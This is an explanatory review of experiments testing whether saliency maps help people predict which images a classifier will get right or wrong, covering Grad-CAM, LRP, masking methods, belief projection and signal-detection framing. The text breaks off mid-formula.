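# Do saliency maps help people judge which image features affect a model's accuracy?

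## Saliency maps and how their usefulness is tested

A saliency map is a picture, shown over or beside an image, that marks the regions that most influenced a model's output. The most common form is a heatmap, with warm colours on the most influential pixels. Researchers compute these maps mainly for neural networks, whose decisions depend on millions of learned numbers that people cannot interpret directly.

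In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of a train that a neural network labels correctly. The saliency map highlights the lines beneath the train rather than the locomotive, and the researchers suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. A second photograph fits this interpretation, because the network reports a train where there is none and the map highlights edges that look like rails. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) describe the same shortcut in a classifier that was not a neural network and that won a competition on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. It identified trains by rails, boats by water, and horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures.

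Suppose a classifier detects trains only by looking for rails. Of 100 photographs, 50 show a train. The rails are visible in 45 of these, but in the other 5 the train is in a museum hall where the floor hides the track. Of the 50 photographs without a train, 5 show empty track. The classifier gets 90 of the 100 right, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Case correctness is whether it is right about a single image. For example, it is right about a train on visible rails and wrong about a train in the museum. Papers use "AI accuracy" for either measure, though most saliency map experiments that report an effect of AI accuracy mean case correctness. A person could predict which ten images the classifier would get wrong by knowing that it relies on rails, but not by knowing only that it is 90% accurate.

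### How the maps are made

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks. These networks apply small filters to the image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern appears. The network then outputs a score for each class. The main kinds of saliency map differ in how they trace a class's score back to the image.

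Gradient-based maps use the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. In the notation of *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the map for class $c$ and image $x$ is $|\partial F_c(x)/\partial x|$, where $F_c$ is the class score. A pixel is bright if a tiny change in its value would change the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

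Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ in a late layer by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that map. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Late layers have coarse grids, so the result is usually a blurry patch when stretched to the size of the image. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) credit Grad-CAM with making class activation maps practical for ordinary convolutional networks.

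Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score for a class and works backwards through the network. Each layer's share of the score is divided among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a relevance value. These values add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. Negative values mark evidence against the class.

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. The experimenter covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for each patch. One map may take hundreds or thousands of runs, so these methods can need a lot of computing time.

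An attention map displays the weights that some models compute, as they process an image, for how much each part of it contributes to the next step. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. A technique called attention rollout combines the weights from all its layers into one map. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention alone is not an explanation, because information also reaches the output by paths that bypass it.

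The best saliency method can differ between networks. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which now dominate computer vision. Most of the experiments with human participants date from 2018 to 2022 and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the same method might well have given participants a different map if applied to a current model.

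### What a map leaves out

The train map supports a guess about rails, but confirming it takes another experiment, like the one Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran on the horse pictures in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their heatmaps for the competition-winning type of classifier highlighted the tag in the corner of the photograph, but measuring how much the tag mattered required editing the images. When they cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened significantly. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

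People who see only the map have to do that experiment in their heads. The map's colours don't show whether the score would fall by a factor of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 if the feature were absent, a question Alqaraawi and colleagues raise. Masking maps come closest because they record the fall in the score, but the viewer sees shades of red rather than the size of the fall, and a patch may cover only part of the feature. Samek and Müller add that a heatmap does not show whether two bright regions matter separately or only in combination.

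A saliency map also doesn't show what the model extracted from a region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a map for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, that mainly highlights the head, which has a black eye and a red stripe. The map would look much the same whether the model relied on colour, shape or both. In the paper's examples, the maps highlight the head or upper body for almost every species, so a viewer learns little about what separates one bird from another.

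Saliency maps highlight locations, but some properties that can affect a model's output, such as contrast and lighting, apply across the whole image. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that a map highlighting an ear or a leg may lead people to discount these properties.

Eshghi and colleagues note that a visually sharp saliency map may be unfaithful, meaning that the model's output did not depend on the regions it highlights, and that a faithful map may reveal an unwanted shortcut. A viewer who sees the rails highlighted cannot tell from the map alone whether the model relied on them or the map is unfaithful.

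### Questions about images

Much of the evidence comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and has to produce the answer. This task is more open than classification, where a model chooses from a list of labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) points out that VQA requires many abilities. A model has to count to say how many dogs there are, judge the whole scene to say whether it is raining, and find an object in a particular place to say what is behind the chair.

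The relevant region thus depends on the question, which is one reason attention became common in VQA models and attention maps are the usual saliency maps there. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that attends to the words of the question as well as to the image, and participants could see both sets of weights.

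In VQA-v1, the first large dataset for visual question answering (VQA), "yes" was the answer to about 56% of the yes/no questions, and a model could exploit such regularities with little use of the image. To make this harder, its successor, VQA-v2, pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question. An attention map may highlight the umbrella that a question asks about even when the model's answer depended mostly on the question's wording.

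### Testing whether a map helps

Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and sorted the tests by where they direct the participant's attention. In AI-focused tasks, participants judge the model, while in image-focused tasks they judge the image, with the model as an aid.

In the most direct AI-focused task, participants write down the features they think the model relies on, such as "rails" or "legs", and researchers sort the answers into categories. Unless the researchers know from another source which features the model uses, they cannot tell whether an answer is right, and a participant can do well by repeating whatever the map highlighted.

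Output prediction avoids this, because people predict what the model will answer and the experimenter checks their predictions against its actual output. Participants usually see examples of the model's output first. For example, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used line plots instead of photographs, participants completed 20 training trials, each followed by the AI's actual classification, and then 20 test trials without that feedback. Their score was the share of test predictions that matched the AI's classification. For the empty track in the imaginary collection, the correct prediction is "train", even though that label is wrong.

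In correctness prediction, people say whether the model will be right. When there are only two labels and anyone can judge the image, this is equivalent to output prediction, because someone who expects the model to answer "train" for an empty track also expects an error. The two tasks differ in visual question answering (VQA). The model in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments chose among 1,000 possible answers, so a participant might predict that it would miscount a crowd without predicting the number it would give. The tasks also differ when the image shows an unfamiliar bird, since a person may guess which species the model will name without knowing whether that species is correct.

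In the most common image-focused task, participants see the image, the model's answer and perhaps a map, then give their own answer, which the experimenter scores against the truth. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) set up both AI-focused and image-focused tasks with the same pictures of food, using example plates and lists of ingredients as the explanations. One group predicted whether the AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of a meal. Another group made that judgement themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers were concerned that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision may barely look at it. If they are right, success in an AI-focused task is weak evidence that a map will help people make decisions.

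Where the map appears also matters. Some experimenters show it on the test image, and others only on the examples that people study beforehand. A map on the test image may contain clues to the model's answer, because it is computed for that answer. Maps on the examples can help people only if they apply what they learned to new images.

None of these scores means much alone. A participant who predicted that the model would be right for all 100 train photographs would score 90% in correctness prediction without understanding the model. Experimenters therefore compare results with a control condition, which is a group or a set of trials without the explanation being tested. What this comparison can show depends on what the control participants see. Buçinca and colleagues had two control groups for the image-focused task, one with no AI and one with the AI's recommendation but no explanation.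 Only a comparison with the second group isolates the effect of the explanation, because an advantage over people with no AI might come from the recommendation. Participants may also improve through practice, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave feedback during training both to people who saw maps and to people who did not.

A test can compare saliency maps with a substitute, such as a map that marks whatever stands out to the eye regardless of what the network computed. Random guessing is a much weaker standard, as Müller remarks. If people do equally well with the substitute, the saliency map's information about the model did not help them, though the highlighting may have.

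Many researchers have instead asked people how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with the explanation. These ratings are no substitute for measured performance. People need the right amount of trust, as Buçinca and colleagues put it, and more is not better in itself. If someone's trust rises equally for the express and for the museum locomotive, they have become more confident but no better at telling the two cases apart.

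Satisfaction ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that almost any explanation pleases people more than none, so a higher rating than the control group's reveals little about an explanation's quality. They recommend comparison with a placebo, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. In their chess lessons, the placebo states that the recommended move is the most advantageous one, while the real explanation states that the pawn forks the king and the rook. Ratings are still somewhat useful, since people who dislike a map may stop consulting it.

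In experiments, saliency maps have sometimes helped people work out which features make a model right or wrong, sometimes made no difference and sometimes done harm. Even tests that look alike have sometimes given different results, and the result often depends on whether the model was right about the image in question. This is surprising because the maps seem well suited to the task. If a map marks the rails in a picture, a viewer who notices should be able to predict that the model will succeed on the viaduct image and fail on the museum image.

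## Naming a classifier's features and predicting its output

In one experiment, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps helped 64 people with technical backgrounds notice which features a network relies on, such as rails, and predict its output for new photographs. The maps greatly changed which features people named but improved their predictions only slightly.

The researchers used VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC. They deliberately did not aim for the best accuracy then possible, because they wanted to study how people learn a model's limitations as well as its strengths. A PASCAL VOC photograph can contain several objects, so the network scores each of 20 classes separately and reports every class whose score passes that class's threshold.

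All participants judged the same 14 test photographs, seven for the class "cat" and seven for "horse". The network correctly reported the animal in six of them (true positives), reported an animal that was not there in four (false positives), and missed an animal that was present in four (false negatives). The set contained no true negatives, photographs in which the network correctly reports no animal. The researchers chose photographs with middling scores. In their pilot studies, people could hardly predict the result when the score was near the threshold, and could easily predict it when the score was high.

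Participants saw 12 similar photographs from the training data above each test photograph, with the network's result for each: six true positives, three false negatives and three false positives. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, beside each example. Independently of this, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores for each example, which made four groups. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph. Participants wrote down two or three features that they thought the network relied on, predicted whether it would report the animal, and rated their confidence. They received £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

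People who saw maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045, meaning that a difference this large would arise in about 4.5% of such experiments if maps had no effect). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and the study was small for detecting an effect of that size. The bar charts made no significant difference. The maps also did not change people's confidence, which averaged "slightly confident" in every group.

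The maps helped people relative to the control condition, but both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time. That strategy would have scored 71% because the network labeled ten of the 14 test photographs as containing the animal, correctly or not. Participants could have guessed from the examples that "yes" was usually the right answer, since the network had given nine of every 12 that label.

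The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named. The researchers sorted people's answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour or image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people who saw maps, and 54.6% of those named by people who did not. For horses, the maps led people to mention legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and background and colour less often.

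### Where the improvement arose

Across all participants, predictions were right for 79.4% of the true positives, 46.9% of the false positives and 36.7% of the false negatives. Participants predicted a correct output in 67.3% of cases, but the network was correct in only 42.9%.

The paper does not break these rates down by group, but its conclusion gives 49.2% for false positives and 43.8% for false negatives, apparently for the people who saw maps. If each half of the experiment had 32 people, all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of predictions, and subtraction gives the remaining figures. The table below is a reconstruction based on that assumption, and Alqaraawi and colleagues did not report it themselves.

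| Network's result | Correct predictions with maps | Correct predictions without maps | Extra correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (6 photographs) | 153 of 192 (79.7%) | 152 of 192 (79.2%) | 1 |
| False positive (4 photographs) | 63 of 128 (49.2%) | 57 of 128 (44.5%) | 6 |
| False negative (4 photographs) | 56 of 128 (43.8%) | 38 of 128 (29.7%) | 18 |
| All 14 photographs | 272 of 448 (60.7%) | 247 of 448 (55.1%) | 25 |

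Of the 25 extra correct predictions, 24 were for photographs that the network got wrong, including 18 where it missed an animal. With maps, people expected the network to find 80% of the animals that it did find and 56% of those that it missed. Without maps, the figures were 79% and 70%, a much smaller difference. The maps don't seem to have simply made people more doubtful about the network, since that should also have made their predictions worse for the animals that it found.

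The gain on false negatives is odd, because Alqaraawi and colleagues considered their maps close to useless. These maps usually highlight very little. Perhaps the maps of successful examples taught people which parts of a cat or horse the network needed, and they noticed when a test photograph lacked them. That is a guess, and the pattern may be an accident. It rests on four photographs in which the network missed the animal, and one of them could account for all 18 extra predictions. The researchers warn that their design does not support conclusions about differences between outcomes, because they did not fully counterbalance the order of the tasks and included no true negatives. Other experimenters have since designed studies to compare outcomes.

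### From a feature to a prediction

The imaginary classifier detects trains only by their rails, so a person who can name that feature can predict every output. VGG16 combines many features, so a person who can list them still has to work out whether together they lead to a detection.

Suppose a network detects a horse when its score passes 0.5, and the score is the sum of contributions from the legs, back and saddle. In one version, the legs contribute 0.4 and the other two 0.2 each. A horse behind a fence that hides its legs then scores 0.4, and the network misses it. In another version, the legs contribute 0.2 and the other two 0.3 each, so the same horse scores 0.6 and the network detects it. Saliency maps of an unobstructed horse would highlight the same three places for both versions and differ only in shade. Someone who listed "legs, back, saddle" would be right about both versions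 but couldn't tell from that list which one would miss the horse behind the fence.

Real networks are harder to predict than this because the features' contributions do not simply add up. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that one feature's effect may depend on whether another is present, and that people must also recognise the feature in a new image, at a different size and from a different angle. A list of highlighted parts also won't predict that the network will miss a horse because the photograph is dark.

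Saliency maps also don't show what evidence is missing. A person can easily say that a horse's head is out of the frame, but a saliency map marks only what supported the class. If little in the image supported it, the map is mostly blank and doesn't show what would have raised the score. People need that information to predict a false negative.

The researchers propose supplementing maps with a measure that covers many images, such as how strongly the presence of a nose affects the class "cat". They mention an existing technique that does this for concepts the user chooses, such as how much stripes matter to "zebra". They also note that people can look at only a few example maps, and that little was known about which ones they should see.

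### Whether people understood the features or repeated them

This assumes that the people who saw maps had learned the right features. The researchers had no independent record of which features VGG16 used, so they could not tell how much of the 83.9% came from people who only repeated what the maps highlighted.

Checking the answers requires a model whose rule the experimenters know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment with such a model, in which 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would label line plots. The AI labelled a plot A if one short stretch of the line contained a peak, and B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. They could also see the heatmap during the test, but it did not reveal the label, since they still had to look at the line beneath it.

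Even when the heatmaps were entirely correct, only 14 of 51 people named the peak or valley afterwards. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the highlighted area, and six gave no pattern or described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The 51 people scored 69.0% on average, where guessing would give 50%, but they were split between those who predicted very well and those who stayed near chance.

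Some of those who predicted well named the wrong pattern. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have followed a different rule that gave similar answers. In the group whose heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by 85%, slightly more people named the pattern (17 of 51), but the average score was lower, at 62.5%. The difference in scores was too uncertain to show whether the small displacement did any harm. A line plot has no ears or legs to recognise, so people can't guess from familiar parts as they do with photographs, but this also makes the task less like reading a saliency map of a horse. Still, the result weakens the idea that everyone learns to name features before they can predict the output. It also differs from the 2020 result, in which people named more of the highlighted features but predicted only a little better.

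### Choosing between models and estimating their accuracy

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) compared participants' descriptions with their decisions in a setting closer to an engineer's work. The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven conditions. In the first task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled data, with cars, vans and trucks in place of buses and trains, so it in effect detected cars. In the second task, participants saw a photograph and a copy with a large blurred rectangle, and predicted whether a network would change its answer.

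Six groups of participants each saw one kind of map, either SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle" map that the researchers drew using simple rules to point towards the right answer. For each kind, one group saw maps only on the 32 training examples, and another also saw them on the test images. A seventh group saw no maps.

No kind of map significantly improved performance on either task. In choosing between the networks, people without maps were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw SmoothGrad maps on the examples only and 48.9% for people who saw them on the test images too. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and large differences are likely with only about six people in a group. The oracle result is harder to blame on the maps, because the difference between the two oracle maps on the test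 images always revealed the better network, yet people who had them scored only 75.6%. Their written comments show that they interpreted the highlighting in many ways.

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately but did not improve their decisions. Their figures support this only for the oracle map in the first task. In that task, 41.7% of the people who saw oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

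In the blurring task, people who saw saliency maps gave worse descriptions of the network's behavior. They had to discover that if the network had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 33.3% of those with oracle maps and 12.5% of those with real maps. The first figure probably represents five people out of six, so its exact size means little, but the gap is wide. One participant who had seen Grad-CAM maps gave a different explanation, that the vehicles were seen at too steep an angle.

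Judging from the comments, one possible reason is that inspecting each image more closely distracted people from a pattern visible only across many images. When maps appeared only on the examples, 38.9% of people mentioned comparing a test image with similar examples. When every image had a map, only 5.55% did, and some people described only reading the map in front of them. Such distraction would be a drawback of showing the map on the test image, the arrangement that otherwise gives people the most information.

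In a larger experiment for *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants looked at three photographs with saliency maps and estimated the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, as the percentage of such photographs it would classify correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

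Each participant saw only one kind of map, made by Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive values and tends to trace edges. LIME hides segments of the image in many combinations and displays the segments that mattered most. With Grad-CAM, people's estimates of accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average. The errors were about two points larger with guided backpropagation and three points larger with LIME. When people predicted the classifier's output for single photographs, they were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME, and only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant.

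Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so these figures rank three methods but don't show whether any of them helped. An error rate of 37% is better than random guessing, but a participant who marked every classification as correct would have erred as often as ResNet-50 did. For an accurate network, that could easily be less than 37%. Before the main trials, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps.

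The researchers also counted the features that people thought the network used, as in the 2020 study, but left the count out of their main results because a longer list does not necessarily mean better understanding. In a footnote, they report that people named more features with guided backpropagation than with LIME. The two groups did not differ significantly in estimating the network's accuracy or predicting its output for single photographs. Guided backpropagation also did best on four of the study's seven automated measures of map quality, but it was not the most useful map for people.

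### Whether the maps contain the information

People may do poorly at these tasks because they read the maps badly, or because the maps contain little information about the model's errors. One way to separate these explanations is to test the maps without human readers. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays. They examined 303,768 decisions by each model, at the original hospital and at two others, in the United States and Vietnam. For each map, they measured how strongly the highlighting was concentrated in the relevant part of the chest, then tested whether this measurement helped a program detect the model's errors.

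Adding the map score to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection. The area under the curve is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision, and the map score never raised it by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, highlighting in the right place was associated with correct decisions at one hospital and with errors at another.

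A person can see more in a map than one number captures, and would easily notice a shortcut such as the rails, whatever the score. But the study undermines a rule that many people probably use, which is to expect a correct answer when the map highlights the object and an error when it does not. If the rule fails for a program with hundreds of thousands of cases, giving people better instructions will not make it work.

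### Maps that show the effect of removing a region

If people fail at prediction because a saliency map doesn't show what would happen without a feature, showing them should help. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) designed such an explanation in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that still gave VGG-type networks at least 90% of their original confidence when the rest of the image was hidden. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Many images had several such sets. The search found about two per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch.

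This makes it hard to predict a network's output from a single heatmap. In the paper's example, a photograph of a goldfinch, any one of three regions is enough for the network to recognise the bird. A heatmap can't show that these regions are alternatives. If it highlights one of them, a reader may conclude that covering that region would make the network fail, but the network can still recognise the bird as long as another region is visible.

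Shitole and colleagues therefore drew a diagram they call a structured attention graph. The top of the graph shows up to three different sets of patches that are sufficient by themselves. Versions with one more patch removed appear below each set, labelled with the network's confidence, so the viewer can see how much each removal lowers it. The graph stops when the confidence falls below 40%.

To test it, they showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two copies that had different regions hidden, and asked which copy the network would classify with more confidence. The students answered once without an explanation and again with one. Students given the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten. Those given a heatmap averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, a method that searches for the regions whose removal most reduces the score. Guessing would have given five.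 *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review of this work, reports that both heatmaps slightly lowered performance compared with no explanation, though not significantly, while the graph raised it from 57% to 86%. The review suggests that the heatmaps may have misled people into concentrating on one explanation when there were several.

The students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas those with heatmaps were equally confident either way. The graph took longer to read. Students using it could also click on one of the two copies to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with that copy. Scores fell when the researchers removed either the clicking or the graph structure in a test with 40 more participants, but the graph without clicking still led to higher scores than the heatmaps.

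The improvement is far larger than the one in the 2020 experiment, but the task was also much easier. Students answered questions about a photograph while looking at its graph, which showed the network's confidence for similar fragments of that photograph. They could almost look up the answer by comparing the hidden regions with the graph. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants had to predict the output for a photograph without such information. The graph supplies the missing weights for only one image, and we can't tell from the experiment whether people who have studied several graphs can predict the network's output for the next image.

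An explanation of this kind also has to predict correctly what happens when part of the image is removed, which is hard for vision transformers because they mix information from across the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined classifiers that divide an object into parts and report how much evidence each part supplied. When a part was painted over with a flat colour, existing models of this type still assigned the blank area 75% to 95% of the original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. A person who believed the explanation would greatly overestimate how much covering that part matters.

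Their own classifier processes each part separately and credits a painted-over part with only 3% of its former evidence. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a part is 0.94 for its explanations, against at most 0.34 for the competing methods. Neither figure measures how well people can predict the classifier's output from the explanations.

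## Correct and incorrect predictions compared

Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment could not establish whether saliency maps help people predict a network's errors more than its correct answers. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to make that comparison in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They found that saliency maps made people much better at predicting the network's errors and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers, so the overall benefit depends on how often the network is wrong.

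Participants predicted which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each of 89 photographs. The network had labelled 30 of them correctly. Of the 59 it had mislabelled, 29 were ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and 30 were natural adversarial images. These are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but classifiers mislabel with high confidence. For an error, the options were the true label and the network's wrong one. For example, the network labelled an accordion as a vacuum cleaner in an ordinary photograph and as a breastplate in an adversarial one. For a correct answer, the options were the true label and the category the network most often confused with it. Someone who always chose the true label would therefore predict every correct answer and none of the errors.

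The researchers divided 160 people into four groups of 40. One group saw only the photograph and the two labels. Another also saw saliency maps, a third also saw example photographs from both categories, and the fourth saw the maps and the examples as well. A masking method produced the maps. Participants with maps saw one on the test photograph, computed for the label the network had chosen.

### From coefficients to probabilities

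Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which adds up effects on a log-odds scale. If $p$ is the probability that a person predicts the network's label correctly, the log-odds are $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A total of $x$ converts back to a probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so a total of zero means a probability of 50%.

For an adversarial error without any explanation, the total is −1.06, or 25.7%. Maps add 1.01, which gives −0.05, or 48.8%.

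Without maps, the log-odds for an ordinary error are 0.09 higher, at −0.97, which is a probability of 27.5%. Maps add less here because the regression includes a −0.29 correction for maps on ordinary errors. With maps, the log-odds are −0.97 + 1.01 − 0.29 = −0.25, a probability of 43.8%.

Without maps, the log-odds for a correct answer are 3.58 (a probability of 97.3%), and those for an adversarial error are 4.64 lower. Maps add 1.01 to the log-odds, but a correction of −1.71 applies to correct answers. Maps therefore lower the log-odds for a correct answer by 0.70, to 2.88 (94.7%).

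The same arithmetic gives the figures for the other two groups:

| Network's result | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary error | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Correct answer | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

People did better with maps than with examples in every row, and adding examples to maps made their results worse. Even with maps, they predicted fewer than half of the errors.

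### How often the network must be wrong

Let $e$ be the share of images that the network gets wrong. For ordinary errors, maps raise correct predictions by 16.3 percentage points on that share and lower them by 2.6 points on the rest:

$$\text{net gain} = 0.163\,e - 0.026\,(1-e)$$

This is zero when $e = 0.026/(0.163+0.026)$, or about 14%. Below that error rate, maps make people's predictions worse overall.

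ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, according to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, a later study that used the same network. At that rate, it would get 239 of 1,000 photographs wrong. With maps, people would correctly predict 39 more of those errors but 20 fewer of the 761 correct answers, a net gain of 19 correct predictions. If a better classifier got only 50 of the 1,000 wrong, people with maps would correctly predict 8 more errors but 25 fewer correct answers, a net loss of 17.

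The calculation describes an average participant choosing between two labels, one of which is always the network's. It also assumes that maps have the same effects as errors become rarer, which is doubtful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare come to answer "no" more often and miss more of the cases that occur. The network misclassified two thirds of the photographs in Folke and colleagues' experiment, and people who had worked with a 95% accurate classifier for a month might look at its maps very differently.

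The 14% break-even rate is also imprecise, mainly because the loss on correct answers is small and hard to estimate. If the true effect on correct answers were half the estimated 0.70, the break-even rate would be about 6%, and if it were 1.5 times the estimate, the rate would be about 22%. The formula also treats overlooking an error and doubting a correct answer as equally bad. If overlooking an error is five times as bad, maps are worth having once the network errs on about 3% of images.

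### Belief projection

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), people who saw no explanation predicted 97% of the model's correct answers and only about a quarter of its errors, so they mostly chose the true label. The same research group had found this pattern earlier and named it belief projection, the tendency to expect that the model will classify an image as one would oneself. The study analysed data from 631 people recruited online and assigned to 15 conditions. Participants read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, then made the same two-way choice for 150 photographs without feedback. The robot, a version of ResNet-50, misclassified about 100 of them.

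A person who recognised every object and assumed the network did too would predict all the correct answers and none of the errors, and score 33% overall. The 76 people who saw only the photograph and the names of the two categories predicted 85.3% of the correct answers and 32.5% of the errors. They scored 49.8% overall, no better than chance. Another 66 people also saw saliency maps and helpful examples, which the researchers had chosen because they led a simulated learner to the network's label. This group predicted 78.9% of the correct answers and 44.0% of the errors, and scored 55.0% overall. Individual results varied more than in the first group, so some people evidently got much more from the explanations than others.

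On these figures, the break-even error rate for maps and examples together is about 36%. For ordinary errors in Folke and colleagues' experiment, the rate for the same combination is about 45%. Both rates are far above the 14% for maps alone, and above ResNet-50's error rate.

Yang and colleagues also asked seven raters which pairs of categories they could tell apart. A barn and a flagpole, for example, are easier to distinguish than a Yorkshire terrier and a silky terrier. With familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors, as expected if people project their own beliefs onto the network. Saliency maps reduced both effects. For one photograph of a barn that the network classified as a flagpole, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. Anyone who knows what a barn looks like can see that the weathervane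 is an odd feature to judge it by, so maps are most useful for catching errors about familiar things.

Whole examples, by contrast, mainly helped people predict the network's correct answers. Compared with randomly chosen examples, helpful ones raised the log-odds of predicting a correct answer by 0.77, while their effect on errors was 0.06 and not significant. They were most useful for unfamiliar categories. Someone who has never heard of silky terriers may learn how the breeds differ from two photographs of each terrier, and then see why the network gave the right answer.

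However, the familiarity result has a simpler explanation. People may assume that the classifier is accurate and just try to pick the true label. They would succeed for barns and often fail for terriers, which would produce the same pattern even if they never considered whether the classifier tends to misclassify terriers. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers better evidence that people project their own difficulties, though onto a language model instead of an image classifier. In the study, 911 people predicted how likely ChatGPT 3.5 was to solve school mathematics problems. Its success was unrelated to how many humans had failed each problem, but participants expected it to do worse on the problems that humans found hard. The effect was about half as strong as when other participants made predictions about a person.

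*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants projected their own choices onto generative AI about as much as onto other people.

Besides explanations, the way an AI is presented can also reduce such projection. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, the best strategy was to give the AI only the problems that humans found hard. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a black box.

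### Better discrimination or more doubt

If people expect too few errors, anything that makes them more suspicious will help them predict errors, even if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. It will also make them mistake more correct answers for errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) proposes using signal detection theory to study how people detect AI errors. The theory distinguishes between discrimination, which is the ability to tell errors from correct answers, and the general readiness to report an error.

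Folke and colleagues' coefficients allow a rough comparison of the maps' effects when the network was right and when it was wrong. Maps raised the log-odds that a person would expect an error by 0.72 when the network made an ordinary error and by 0.70 when it was correct, so they roughly doubled the odds in both cases. The increase was larger for adversarial errors, at 1.01, but the difference between 1.01 and 0.70 is small enough to be chance.

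The usual measure of discrimination in signal detection theory is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

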